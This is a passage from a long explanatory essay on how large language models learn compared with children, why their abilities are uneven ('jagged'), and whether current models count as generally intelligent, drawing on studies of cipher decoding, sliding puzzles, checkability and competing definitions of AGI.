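| Five-year-old | 50 million | 5 |
| BabyLM model after ten passes over 100 million words | 1 billion | 100 |
| Model that begins to learn from examples in a prompt | About 2–4 billion | About 200–400 |
| Large LLM | About 7.5 trillion | About 750,000 |

### One child's recordings

Text captures little of what children experience, so in a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and three co-authors trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one small child's head. The network learned to match each image with the words somebody was saying at the time. When the researchers then gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

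The study shows that a general-purpose method can learn the meanings of some words from a small part of one child's experience, with no built-in knowledge of grammar or objects. It doesn't show that children learn this way. The network received written transcripts, so it didn't have to pick out words from continuous speech. Matching "ball" to a picture of a ball is also a small part of learning to talk.

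In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) later used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data, from three children aged 6 to 32 months. Networks trained on each child's recordings again learned to match words with pictures, so the first result did not depend on one family.

Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objects Before Words* that parents speak only now and then, and often about things that are out of view or lost among other objects. A parent may say "Where's your shoe?" because nobody can see it. To help with this, the paper's system first picks out possible objects in the video and follows them for a short time before and after each remark, then works out which of them the remark might be about. This resembles Frank's suggestion that children have some concepts before they have words for them.

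Children's experience may also suit learning better than a random collection of pictures. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) argues that seeing the same objects repeatedly helps infants generalise from few examples. A baby sees the same cup from hundreds of angles, whereas a set of web photographs may show each cup from only one.

### The slow chess master

LLMs are clearly less sample-efficient than children when learning language from scratch, meaning that they need more data to learn as much. The implications for LLMs' intelligence are disputed.

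The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current LLMs have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case, and a reader's comment there quotes their reply on sample efficiency, which is how much data a learner needs. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a year.

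The reader, Elisa Freschi, objects that the gap between a child and an LLM is too large for such a comparison. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises patterns, while an LLM just learns through the sheer amount of data. But recognising patterns is compatible with learning from a large amount of data. The network trained on clock arithmetic needed many passes over its examples and eventually found a general method.

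A better test of the reply is to compare two learners on a new game. Suppose Ana became a chess master in one year and Ben in ten, and they now play equally well. There is no reason to prefer Ana for a chess tournament tomorrow. But if the organisers switched to a game that neither had played, most people would bet on her. The reply is therefore correct about skills a learner already has, but it doesn't cover new ones, and coping with new problems is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

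Betting on Ana could still be a mistake, because Ben may have spent much of his ten years learning how to study games in general, so that he now picks up new ones quickly. Something similar seems to happen with LLMs. Pretraining is extraordinarily slow, but it gives them the ability to learn from a few examples, which the BabyLM models lack. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people did to master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The amount of data a model needed in pretraining is therefore poor evidence of how much it will need for its next task.

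Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a different complaint in autumn 2025. Mitchell quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing". Generalising means applying what was learned to situations unlike the examples. A learner could be good or bad at this regardless of how many examples it needs. The mistakes about cars and car washes support Sutskever's claim. The results on unfamiliar games count against it, but only for problems with fixed rules and a definite goal, and they came almost a year after he spoke.

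### Learning after training

A deployed LLM can learn a good deal within a conversation. Suppose a clerk tells it that her office leaves public holidays out of its deadlines and that 1 May is a public holiday. If she then asks how many days there are from 3 March to 19 June by that rule, it should answer 107 instead of 108. It can apply the same rule to forty contracts. It can also follow the conventions of an invented language if the prompt explains them.

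None of this changes the model's weights, so when the clerk starts a new conversation the next morning, the model no longer has the rule and gives 108 again.

A harness can reduce the problem by saving notes and adding them to later conversations. But notes are a limited substitute for memory, as suggested by GPT-6 Astra's lower scores on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its notes to rely on. Notes hold only what a person or the model thought worth writing down. After two hundred leave requests, a clerk has a feel for which ones need a second look, but she may never have put it into words. An LLM with good notes may lack that feel, like a capable temp who starts each day by reading the handover file.

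With continual learning, a model's weights would keep improving as it worked. In 2025, Karpathy named the lack of continual learning as one of the main reasons agents could not replace employees. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said. He expected fixing this and the models' other shortcomings to take about a decade.

One obstacle is that new training changes the same weights that hold older skills, so a model that learns one office's procedures may get worse at something else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Models also have low sample efficiency, so a few hundred leave requests are very little to train on. Learning from customers' data also creates a commercial problem, because millions of customers share one set of weights, and a model that learned from one company's files might reveal them to another.

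In 2026, leading systems gained more from better memory than from continual learning. GPT-6 Astra got its best results on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning, but its weights did not change. This is enough for a game that lasts a few hours. When Gul and colleagues announced the 2026 BabyLM challenge, even learning from examples in a prompt was still unsolved at BabyLM's scale.

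For now, most of an LLM's learning happens between versions, as developers collect new data and train a new model to replace the old one every few months. An employer can expect a good clerk to get better at the office's work over time, but the next version of an LLM may improve at other tasks and be worse at the ones the office needs, as GPT-6 Astra was at professional documents.

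## Whether the way models learn explains their uneven strengths

Researchers call the abilities of LLMs jagged because a model can do very well at one task and badly at another that people find no harder. LLMs learn very differently from children, but this difference explains little about the jaggedness unless it lets us predict which tasks a model will do badly. Three more specific ideas allow such predictions. LLMs may be best at what is common in text, at what a program can check, or at what people find hard because evolution did not prepare them for it.

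### What "jagged" means

A model's profile is jagged relative to people if the model does well on one task but badly on another that people find no harder. Uneven scores alone don't make it jagged, because a model that adds two numbers perfectly but cannot prove an open conjecture is uneven in the same way as nearly everyone. People are also jagged relative to LLMs, since they know that a car has to be at the car wash but can't summarise a 300-page contract in a minute.

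The term comes from Andrej Karpathy's July 2024 post *Jagged Intelligence*. He described models that solved complex maths problems but answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger, and models that recognised thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. He wrote that people's abilities, by contrast, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

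Three minutes later, Ethan Mollick replied that he and his co-authors had already called this the "jagged frontier", and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026), in a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the phrase to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and seven others. Drawing on a randomised trial with professionals, they wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and others that seem similarly difficult but that it can't do.

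Models can also be uneven relative to one another. The invented scores in this table show how one kind of unevenness can occur without the other.

| | Olympiad problems | Errands with a hidden catch |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 97% |
| Model X | 60% | 40% |
| Model Y | 75% | 50% |
| Model Z | 90% | 60% |

All three models have uneven strengths compared with people, but Z beats Y and Y beats X on both tests. Something that all LLMs share, such as learning from text, could explain this pattern. To explain why GPT-6 Astra ranks first in mathematics but only third on freelance projects, behind two Claude models, however, we have to look at what each company did differently.

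### What is common in text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tried to predict the weaknesses of LLMs from the task they are pretrained to do. They compare this to tracing human back pain to a body plan that first evolved for walking on four legs. Their main prediction was that LLMs would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

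One such task is the shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Each coded message has one solution for a given shift, and a person who knows the method can decode nonsense as easily as an ordinary sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

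McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability that a model should give to a possible solution is proportional to

P(coded message | solution) × P(solution).

The first factor measures how well the solution fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely that text is in general. If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong solution and the second would not matter. But its decoding is imprecise, so the second factor can determine which solution it gives.

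In one decoding test, the correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the letters favoured "chanted" by 4 to 1, but the sentence with "changed" was 20 times as likely to occur in text. The odds would then be 5 to 1 for "changed". If the model had decoded precisely enough for the letters to favour "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the odds would have been 50 to 1 for "chanted".

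The frequency of the task mattered even more. Of the 25 possible shifts, three are much more common online than the rest: 1, which is the simplest; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people use in forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of these shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other. With a shift of 10, it once turned a sentence about a university professor into "To be or not to be". Difficulty can't explain the gap, because moving letters back two places is no harder than moving them back three.

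Tokens are not a good explanation either, since the models could spell their tokens when the researchers tested them. The effect also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. Models often counted the words in a list more accurately when the total was a multiple of ten. GPT-4 could apply the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)x + 32, but struggled with (7/5)x + 31.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for LLMs, not that LLMs cannot handle them. Claude 3 did well on some shift ciphers with rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method than GPT-4 had.

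### What happened when models learned to reason

Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even when its text is unlikely, so a reasoning model trained this way should depend less on frequency. The same team tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024).

On five tasks that each had a common and a rare version, o1-preview did about equally well on both, whereas each of the older models did much worse on at least some of the rare ones. But the tasks may just have been too easy for o1-preview. When the researchers made two of them harder, it did worse on the rare versions than on the common ones. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was much better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

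Rare tasks could also take more tokens. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Its accuracy also still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, rising on shift ciphers from 47% for the least likely solutions to 92% for the most likely.

One possible reason is that a reasoning model also generates its working token by token. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied shift ciphers and found that likelihood still affected models that wrote out their steps.

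It is unclear how much of this remains in the models of late 2026. In April, Sweigart (2026) gave several chatbots a coded message for *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, and those from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all decoded it. However, he used a common shift, 13, and an ordinary English sentence. A fair test would need a rare shift and an unlikely sentence, and would have to forbid the models from running code, because a short program can decode all 25 shifts equally well.

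The frequency explanation fits the models' mistakes about the car wash, since people seldom write that you need to bring the car to have it washed. The Indian Express points out more generally that the internet records much of what people do online but comparatively little of what happens in the physical world. But frequency in text can't be the whole explanation, because research mathematics is a tiny part of what people write and the best models are now very good at it.

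### What a program can check

Karpathy's November 2025 post *Verifiability* offers an explanation that covers mathematics. Older software automated tasks that programmers could specify step by step. Neural networks can also automate tasks that nobody knows how to specify, as long as the network can practise them. Karpathy says this practice requires a way to start new attempts, make many of them efficiently, and reward each one automatically. Models should therefore improve fastest at mathematics, code and puzzles with definite answers, and more slowly at creative work, strategy, and tasks that mix common sense with knowledge of a particular situation.

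OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts are good evidence that the way models learn explains their uneven strengths. The model that produced them was much better at finding proofs, which a program can check, than at explaining them clearly, which a program can't judge. The same model did both, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. A human mathematician who finds a proof can usually explain it to a colleague.

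Other results fit this explanation less well. No program can easily measure whether an argument has changed somebody's mind, yet AI out-persuaded elite debaters. The best score on the Remote Labor Index also rose steeply in little more than a year, although human evaluators judge its projects. Part of that rise may come from better coding and file handling, which developers can train with automatic checks, but people still had to find the finished work acceptable.

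Models also do badly at some tasks that a program can check easily. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, August (2026) describes spending hours in July trying to get leading models to solve jigsaws, and compares the models to Olympic athletes who can't tie their shoes. His tests were informal, but a jigsaw meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, because software can scramble the pieces again, allow millions of attempts and check where each piece ends up.

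A defender of the checkability explanation can reply that companies had no reason to train models on jigsaws. Karpathy makes a similar point about chess in a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He uses the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to show how abilities depend on what companies put into training. "We are slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing," he says.

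This reply is plausible, but it changes the explanation. We can infer from checkability which tasks companies could train a model to do, but the model's actual strengths depend on which tasks they chose. An outsider would have to know those choices to predict the model's strengths, and companies rarely publish them. Without this information, anyone can explain a success by saying the company must have trained for it and a failure by saying it can't have.

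Models may also seem to lag in creative or strategic work partly because few people have measured how well they do it. Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can grade, so improvement on other tasks is harder to see.

### Ghosts, animals and evolution

The remaining explanation is based on human evolution. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests like an adult, but very hard to make them see and move like a one-year-old. He suggested that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it and find it impressive. On this view, machines should be weakest at the abilities that evolved earliest.

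Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, illustrates how much evolution supplies with a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It would not get far if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as a network does at the start of reinforcement learning. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because developers can't repeat evolution and instead use internet documents to give a network a useful starting point.

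This is why Karpathy calls LLMs ghosts and not animals. In *The space of minds* (Karpathy, 2025), he describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences. He says further training might make LLMs more like animals, or they might end up as different from animals as planes are from birds.

Moravec's view fits people's large lead in physical work and the models' trouble with jigsaws and overlapping circles. But his explanation has three problems.

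The examples may be selective. People remember tasks that are easy for us and hard for machines because they are surprising. They rarely mention that humans and machines can both tell a loud noise from silence, or that both struggle to predict next year's share prices. To test the paradox, researchers would have to list many tasks before looking at how machines do on them, estimate how long ago each ability evolved, and check whether its age predicts machine failure.

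Neural networks have also learned some ancient abilities well, such as recognising faces and voices, which humans do effortlessly. Explaining a mathematical proof is among the most recent human skills, but the model behind the 722 manuscripts did it badly.

Finally, evolution explains why some tasks are easy for us, but not why they are hard for machines. Walking might be hard for machines because it is a difficult problem in itself, or just because the internet contains billions of sentences and hardly any records of what muscles and joints do at each moment. If the second reason is right, the frequency explanation accounts for machines' difficulty with physical work without appealing to evolution.

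The three explanations often agree, so it is hard to tell them apart using only the most famous failures. The table compares them on tasks where at least two disagree, and on physical work, where all three agree.

| Task | If frequency matters | If checkability matters | If evolution matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a rare cipher | Weak | Strong | Strong | GPT-4 weak, o1-preview much better |
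| Research mathematics | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong, though most open problems remain unsolved |
| Explaining a new proof | Weak | Weak | Strong | Sometimes unreadable |
| Arguing about policy in text | Strong | Weak | Unclear | Better than elite debaters |
| Jigsaw puzzles | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak in July 2026 |
| Physical work | Weak | Weak | Weak | People far ahead |

No column matches all the results. Frequency in text and automatic checking together match more of them than either does alone, which makes sense because they correspond to the two main stages of training. A model can become good at arguing by reading arguments and good at mathematics by practising it, but it may have read little about jigsaws and had little practice at them.

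### A model that solves only hard puzzles

Outsiders can only guess what was in a commercial LLM's training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training his own small model on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

Bhatia invented a language with 17 tokens: the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" lists the 16 squares of a scrambled board, then the tile that moves at each step, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. An ordinary program solved a million random boards to produce the training sentences. He then trained a GPT, the same type of network that ChatGPT uses, to predict the next token, using only these sentences.

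The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 it made exactly the moves the program would have made, on two it found a different solution, and on two it failed. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has 16!/2, or about 10 trillion, solvable arrangements, and the training set contained a ten-millionth of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to print a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

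The training data explains why. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. The model started from a million random boards, so there is about a 72% chance that none of them was that close. Only two arrangements are a single move from the solution, and the chance that either was among the starting boards is about one in five million.

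Yet those two arrangements had appeared in the model's training data in another form. Every solved puzzle passes through one of them just before the last move, so the training sentences contained a million examples of what to do there. The model also made that last move correctly at the end of every longer puzzle it solved. It failed when the same position appeared as a starting board, although a person would see at once that the problem was the same.

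This profile is jagged in the sense defined above, clearly because the model trained almost entirely on hard puzzles, whereas people start with easy ones. This explanation can be tested by including enough nearly solved boards in the training set, which should make the failure disappear.

General-purpose LLMs had trouble even with the smaller version of the puzzle, which has eight tiles and only 181,440 solvable arrangements. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four of them without letting them run code. Corrections helped some models, though many of their solutions were long and roundabout. When a separate program supplied the legal moves but no other help, none of the models solved any puzzles. Bhatia's much smaller model did far better on a harder puzzle because it had been trained on it. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't explain the LLMs' failure, although the puzzle might be harder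 to learn for an LLM that also has to handle every other subject.

Training data may not explain every gap. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks of an older type on a game in which weights land in five slots and only the total in one slot affects what happens next. He could read that total from a network's internal activity 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time, so the networks had mostly learned what their task required. Their average error was tiny, but in specially constructed games their predicted probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points. Some errors remained even when he gave the networks the exact totals, so missing knowledge was not the only cause. He leaves open whether the same is true of larger systems.

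### Scores that rise together

LLMs that do well on one test usually do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found this pattern in the results of 591 LLMs on 12 tests. Psychologists call it a general factor when they find it in people. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single score for each model. If every ability depended only on its own training examples, we could predict little about a model's score in physics from its score in law.

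This is evidence against the idea that an LLM is a collection of separately trained tricks. However, the invented scores for models X, Y and Z also have a perfect general factor, and all three models are jagged. A general factor shows that the models' profiles are similar to each other, but they may be very different from ours.

The general factor may also largely reflect how varied the models are. In a group of children aged 3 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. A sample of tiny to very large LLMs has the same problem, since larger models tend to do better at everything. Psychologists usually avoid this by comparing people of similar ages. Comparing only the best models of late 2026 would be more informative. Their rankings in mathematics and freelance work already differ.

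Different ways of learning may lead to similar results, which is another argument against a simple link between learning and abilities. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. For each of many captioned pictures, researchers can find, say, the ten other pictures that an image network represents as most similar, and the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to the picture's caption. They then count how many of those captions belong to those pictures.

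Better language models matched the image networks more closely, even though they had learned from text. The highest score was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so fewer than two in ten would match on average. With a thousand pictures, chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret this partial agreement. Similarity measures can also rise with network size for statistical reasons, so researchers need to correct for size before they attribute the rise to a shared picture of the world.

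Two systems could agree perfectly about which things are alike and still have different abilities. A football commentator and a goalkeeper, for example, may agree about which shots resemble one another, but only the goalkeeper has the skill to save them.

### Different by nature or not yet trained

Many famous weak spots have shrunk or disappeared. Models that write out their reasoning can count the r's in "strawberry", o1-preview did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 stopped missing hidden requirements in questions like the one about the car wash. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that reasoning models scored about 30% higher on a set of simple questions that earlier models often got wrong, and suggests that reasoning may make models' abilities less uneven. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' o1-preview results, though Salesforce sells AI products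 and one of McCoy's co-authors had joined OpenAI.

In 2024 Karpathy thought that the weaknesses were "not fundamental issues" and that models mainly lacked knowledge of what they could and couldn't do. But Sutskever later complained that models generalise badly, and he considered this problem fundamental. A weak spot disappearing doesn't settle the disagreement, because the company may have added examples of that type of question, or the model may have become better at handling questions unlike its examples.

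To tell which happened, researchers can test related tasks that the company did not train for. Suppose somebody adds a thousand boards to Bhatia's training set, all within five moves of the solution. If the new model also solves boards that are ten moves away, it has learned something more general. If it solves only those within five moves, only the limit of its ability has moved. An LLM that needed separate training to get past every such limit would differ from us in a lasting way, even if training could remove every weakness.

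How researchers choose their questions also matters. Suppose a model fails on 1% of 10,000 everyday questions and its successor fails on 0.1%. Critics who search for strange mistakes will still find ten to share, even though the failure rate has fallen by 90%. A useful measure would use a random sample of tasks that people find easy, chosen without looking at any model's answers, with new questions each year. A steady fall in failures would suggest that the weaknesses were mostly due to training. If the failure rate stopped falling while scores on trained tasks kept rising, Sutskever's view would look more likely.

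Physical skills offer a test of the evolutionary explanation. If developers collected as much data on movement and touch as they now have in text, and robots then became as good at plumbing as LLMs are at programming, lack of data would have been the main obstacle. If robots still lagged far behind with comparable data and practice, the cause would be the task or the kind of network, and the evolutionary head start that Moravec described would be much harder to dismiss.

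## Whether uneven strengths can add up to general intelligence

People have uneven strengths too, and nobody thinks a brilliant mathematician lacks general intelligence because she can't sing. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to LLMs in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature commentary by two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist. They argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence, which is the boldest claim against the "glorified chatbot" view.

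They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This requires breadth (abilities in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those fields). They set no exact threshold because they think any threshold would be arbitrary, but they consider it clear that people have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

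Their argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence does not require perfection, similarity to humans or mastery of every field.
2. We infer general intelligence in other people from their behaviour, and we should judge machines in the same way.
3. LLMs behave in ways that would lead us to infer it in a person.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behaviour.

In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence for the third premise. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that we can't demand the third because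 hardly any people reach it.

### Which human abilities count

The first premise is hard to reject outright, since nobody is perfect or has mastered every field. But Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, accuses Chen and colleagues of changing their definition halfway. They define general intelligence by what people can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. When critics object that LLMs have no body, Chen and colleagues call requiring one an anthropocentric bias. They say that we would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Story answers that the alien might well be intelligent, but would not have general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it.

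Chen and colleagues could reply that the definition covers only cognitive tasks, which include deciding which pipe to tighten but not turning the spanner. That reply works for some jobs, but less well for a plumber who finds a leak by touch, because he is thinking and moving at the same time. The definition would be clearer if it covered only tasks that people can do through a computer, the limit Mollick put on his verdict about Claude Fable 5.2. This narrower definition would still cover far more than conversation.

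Will Conner, another commenter, thinks a body matters because general intelligence requires responding to feedback from one's surroundings, which Hawking did all his life. A harness can supply some of this feedback. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again is responding to its surroundings, even if they are only software.

Conner also thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals. Chen and colleagues compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent without wanting anything. The comparison is fair about motives, but deciding which problem deserves attention is also a cognitive task, and models have done badly at it. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them.

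### Judging by behaviour

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, disputes the second premise. He argues that behaviour alone can't be the criterion, because Block's look-up-table machine would behave like a person without being intelligent. He adds that when we credit other people with intelligence, we rely on knowing that they are human and are probably doing something similar to what we do, which he considers ordinary good reasoning rather than bias.

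He compares it to judging whether something in a grocery shop grew on a plant. A glance is normally enough, but you would look harder if you learned that many people had been making imitation fruit and that the shop might stock it. Salvaggio similarly considers it circular to test whether LLMs think by looking for the outward signs of thought, because engineers build them to produce those signs.

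Maudlin is right that a system's history is evidence. This point also answers Chen and colleagues' remark that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have provided. We can do so because we know which abilities usually occur together in humans. A stranger who talks sensibly for five minutes will almost certainly remember tomorrow what we told her, but an LLM that talks equally sensibly may not.

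His analogy also suggests how to test an LLM. Wax fruit looks real, but anyone who bites into it can tell that it isn't. Humanlike conversation is like the fruit's appearance, since developers train for it directly and people are easy to impress. A working program or a proof that passes the Lean check is more like the taste. Salvaggio accepts part of this, saying that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

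A defender of Maudlin could say that "intelligent" is a word like "grown", which describes where something came from as well as what it is like. An apple made in a laboratory isn't grown, even if it is identical to one from a tree. In that sense, LLMs may never be intelligent, but we couldn't infer from this which tasks they can do.

Maudlin requires the behaviour to come about in a way appropriately similar to ours. When another commenter asked whether good enough performance could ever be sufficient by itself, he said no. But he also says we don't yet understand how our brains produce such behaviour, which makes similarity hard to judge. Researchers can still look for intermediate steps inside a network, such as Texas between Dallas and Austin, and finding them is some evidence of intelligence by his standard.

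### Whether token prediction explains it better

In a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) challenges the fourth premise, objecting that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. We do not fully understand how human minds work, so we have no rival explanation of what people do. But engineers built LLMs, and Vannacci thinks the statistical optimisation of token prediction is enough to explain their behaviour. To establish general intelligence, he would want evidence that this known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

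No computer program could meet this standard, because everything a computer does follows from its arithmetic. People would fail it too once neuroscientists fully explained how nerve cells produce behaviour.

Vannacci's asymmetry is also smaller than it looks. Engineers know how they trained an LLM, but not which methods it learned. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Token prediction is a poor alternative explanation because, as Grzankowski and colleagues showed, it is compatible with any output.

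A sceptic can offer a better rival explanation, that an LLM has a large collection of abilities, some broad and some very narrow. This explains failures as well as successes, whereas general intelligence by itself would not lead us to expect GPT-5.4's mistakes about errands that require taking something along. The network that solved hard sliding puzzles but failed on one that was a single move from being solved is an extreme case of a narrow ability that looks broad.

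But the rival explanation does not clearly refute Chen and colleagues. They could reply that people are also collections of broad and narrow abilities, and that an LLM's broad abilities are now broad enough to count as general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games supports this reply.

### Whether the tiers measure one thing

The third premise depends on how much the tests prove. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions and that companies can train for them. They prefer Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's older definition (2007) of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their view, Chen and colleagues can claim success only by weakening the definition.

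Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even when they were told outright that the evidence was uncertain. Chen and colleagues excuse LLMs' false statements by saying that people have false memories too, but a commenter on Daily Nous notes that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where her knowledge is weak.

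This is a real difference in judgement that a count of correct answers would miss. However, the finding applies to the models in that experiment, and developers can train a model to express doubt because they can check its stated confidence against how often it is right.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount AI solutions to Erdős problems, on the grounds that some of these problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. GPT-6 Astra's two proofs are harder to dismiss on those grounds, since Bloom chose the benchmark's conjectures for their difficulty and interest. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint that LLMs depend on people to set up tasks and correct results has held up better. The best system completes 41% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects acceptably, and the people who wrote the briefs had already largely decided what to make.

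Another problem with the tiers is that they don't measure how intelligent an LLM is overall. They are lists of achievements, and an LLM can do something in a higher tier but fail at something in a lower one. This is rare in people, since someone who wins a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad can nearly always hold a conversation and run an errand. If OpenAI's claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture holds up, an LLM will have made a discovery that looks superhuman, while other leading models still make mistakes about errands that belong under "practical reasoning".

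### Scoring each ability separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deals with uneven strengths by measuring each ability separately. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests for individuals draw on this theory.

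The definition divides general intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and divides those into narrower ones with sample tasks. For example, a tester might test long-term storage by asking about the main conflict in a film the system watched last weekend. The table gives scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
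| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores for only these two models, not for the systems that now lead. Some of GPT-5's scores would be too low for those systems. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is much of what GPT-6 Astra does when it plays ARC-AGI-3. Anyone can update the scores, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two testers may get different totals.

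GPT-5 does not have general intelligence by this definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile of abilities. A higher score in mathematics therefore cannot make up for a missing memory.

### How an average hides a zero

A total can still give the impression that it does. Suppose two office assistants take five tests, each marked out of 100.

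| | Reading | Arithmetic | Reasoning | Speaking | Remembering yesterday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Assistant B | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 76 |

Two systems, A and B, could have the same average score on five tests even though B beats A on four of them. If B does badly on the fifth because it can't retain what it learns, somebody has to explain the job to it again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for storing memories, and so have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

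Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the scores combine. He uses the generalised mean of *n* scores,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

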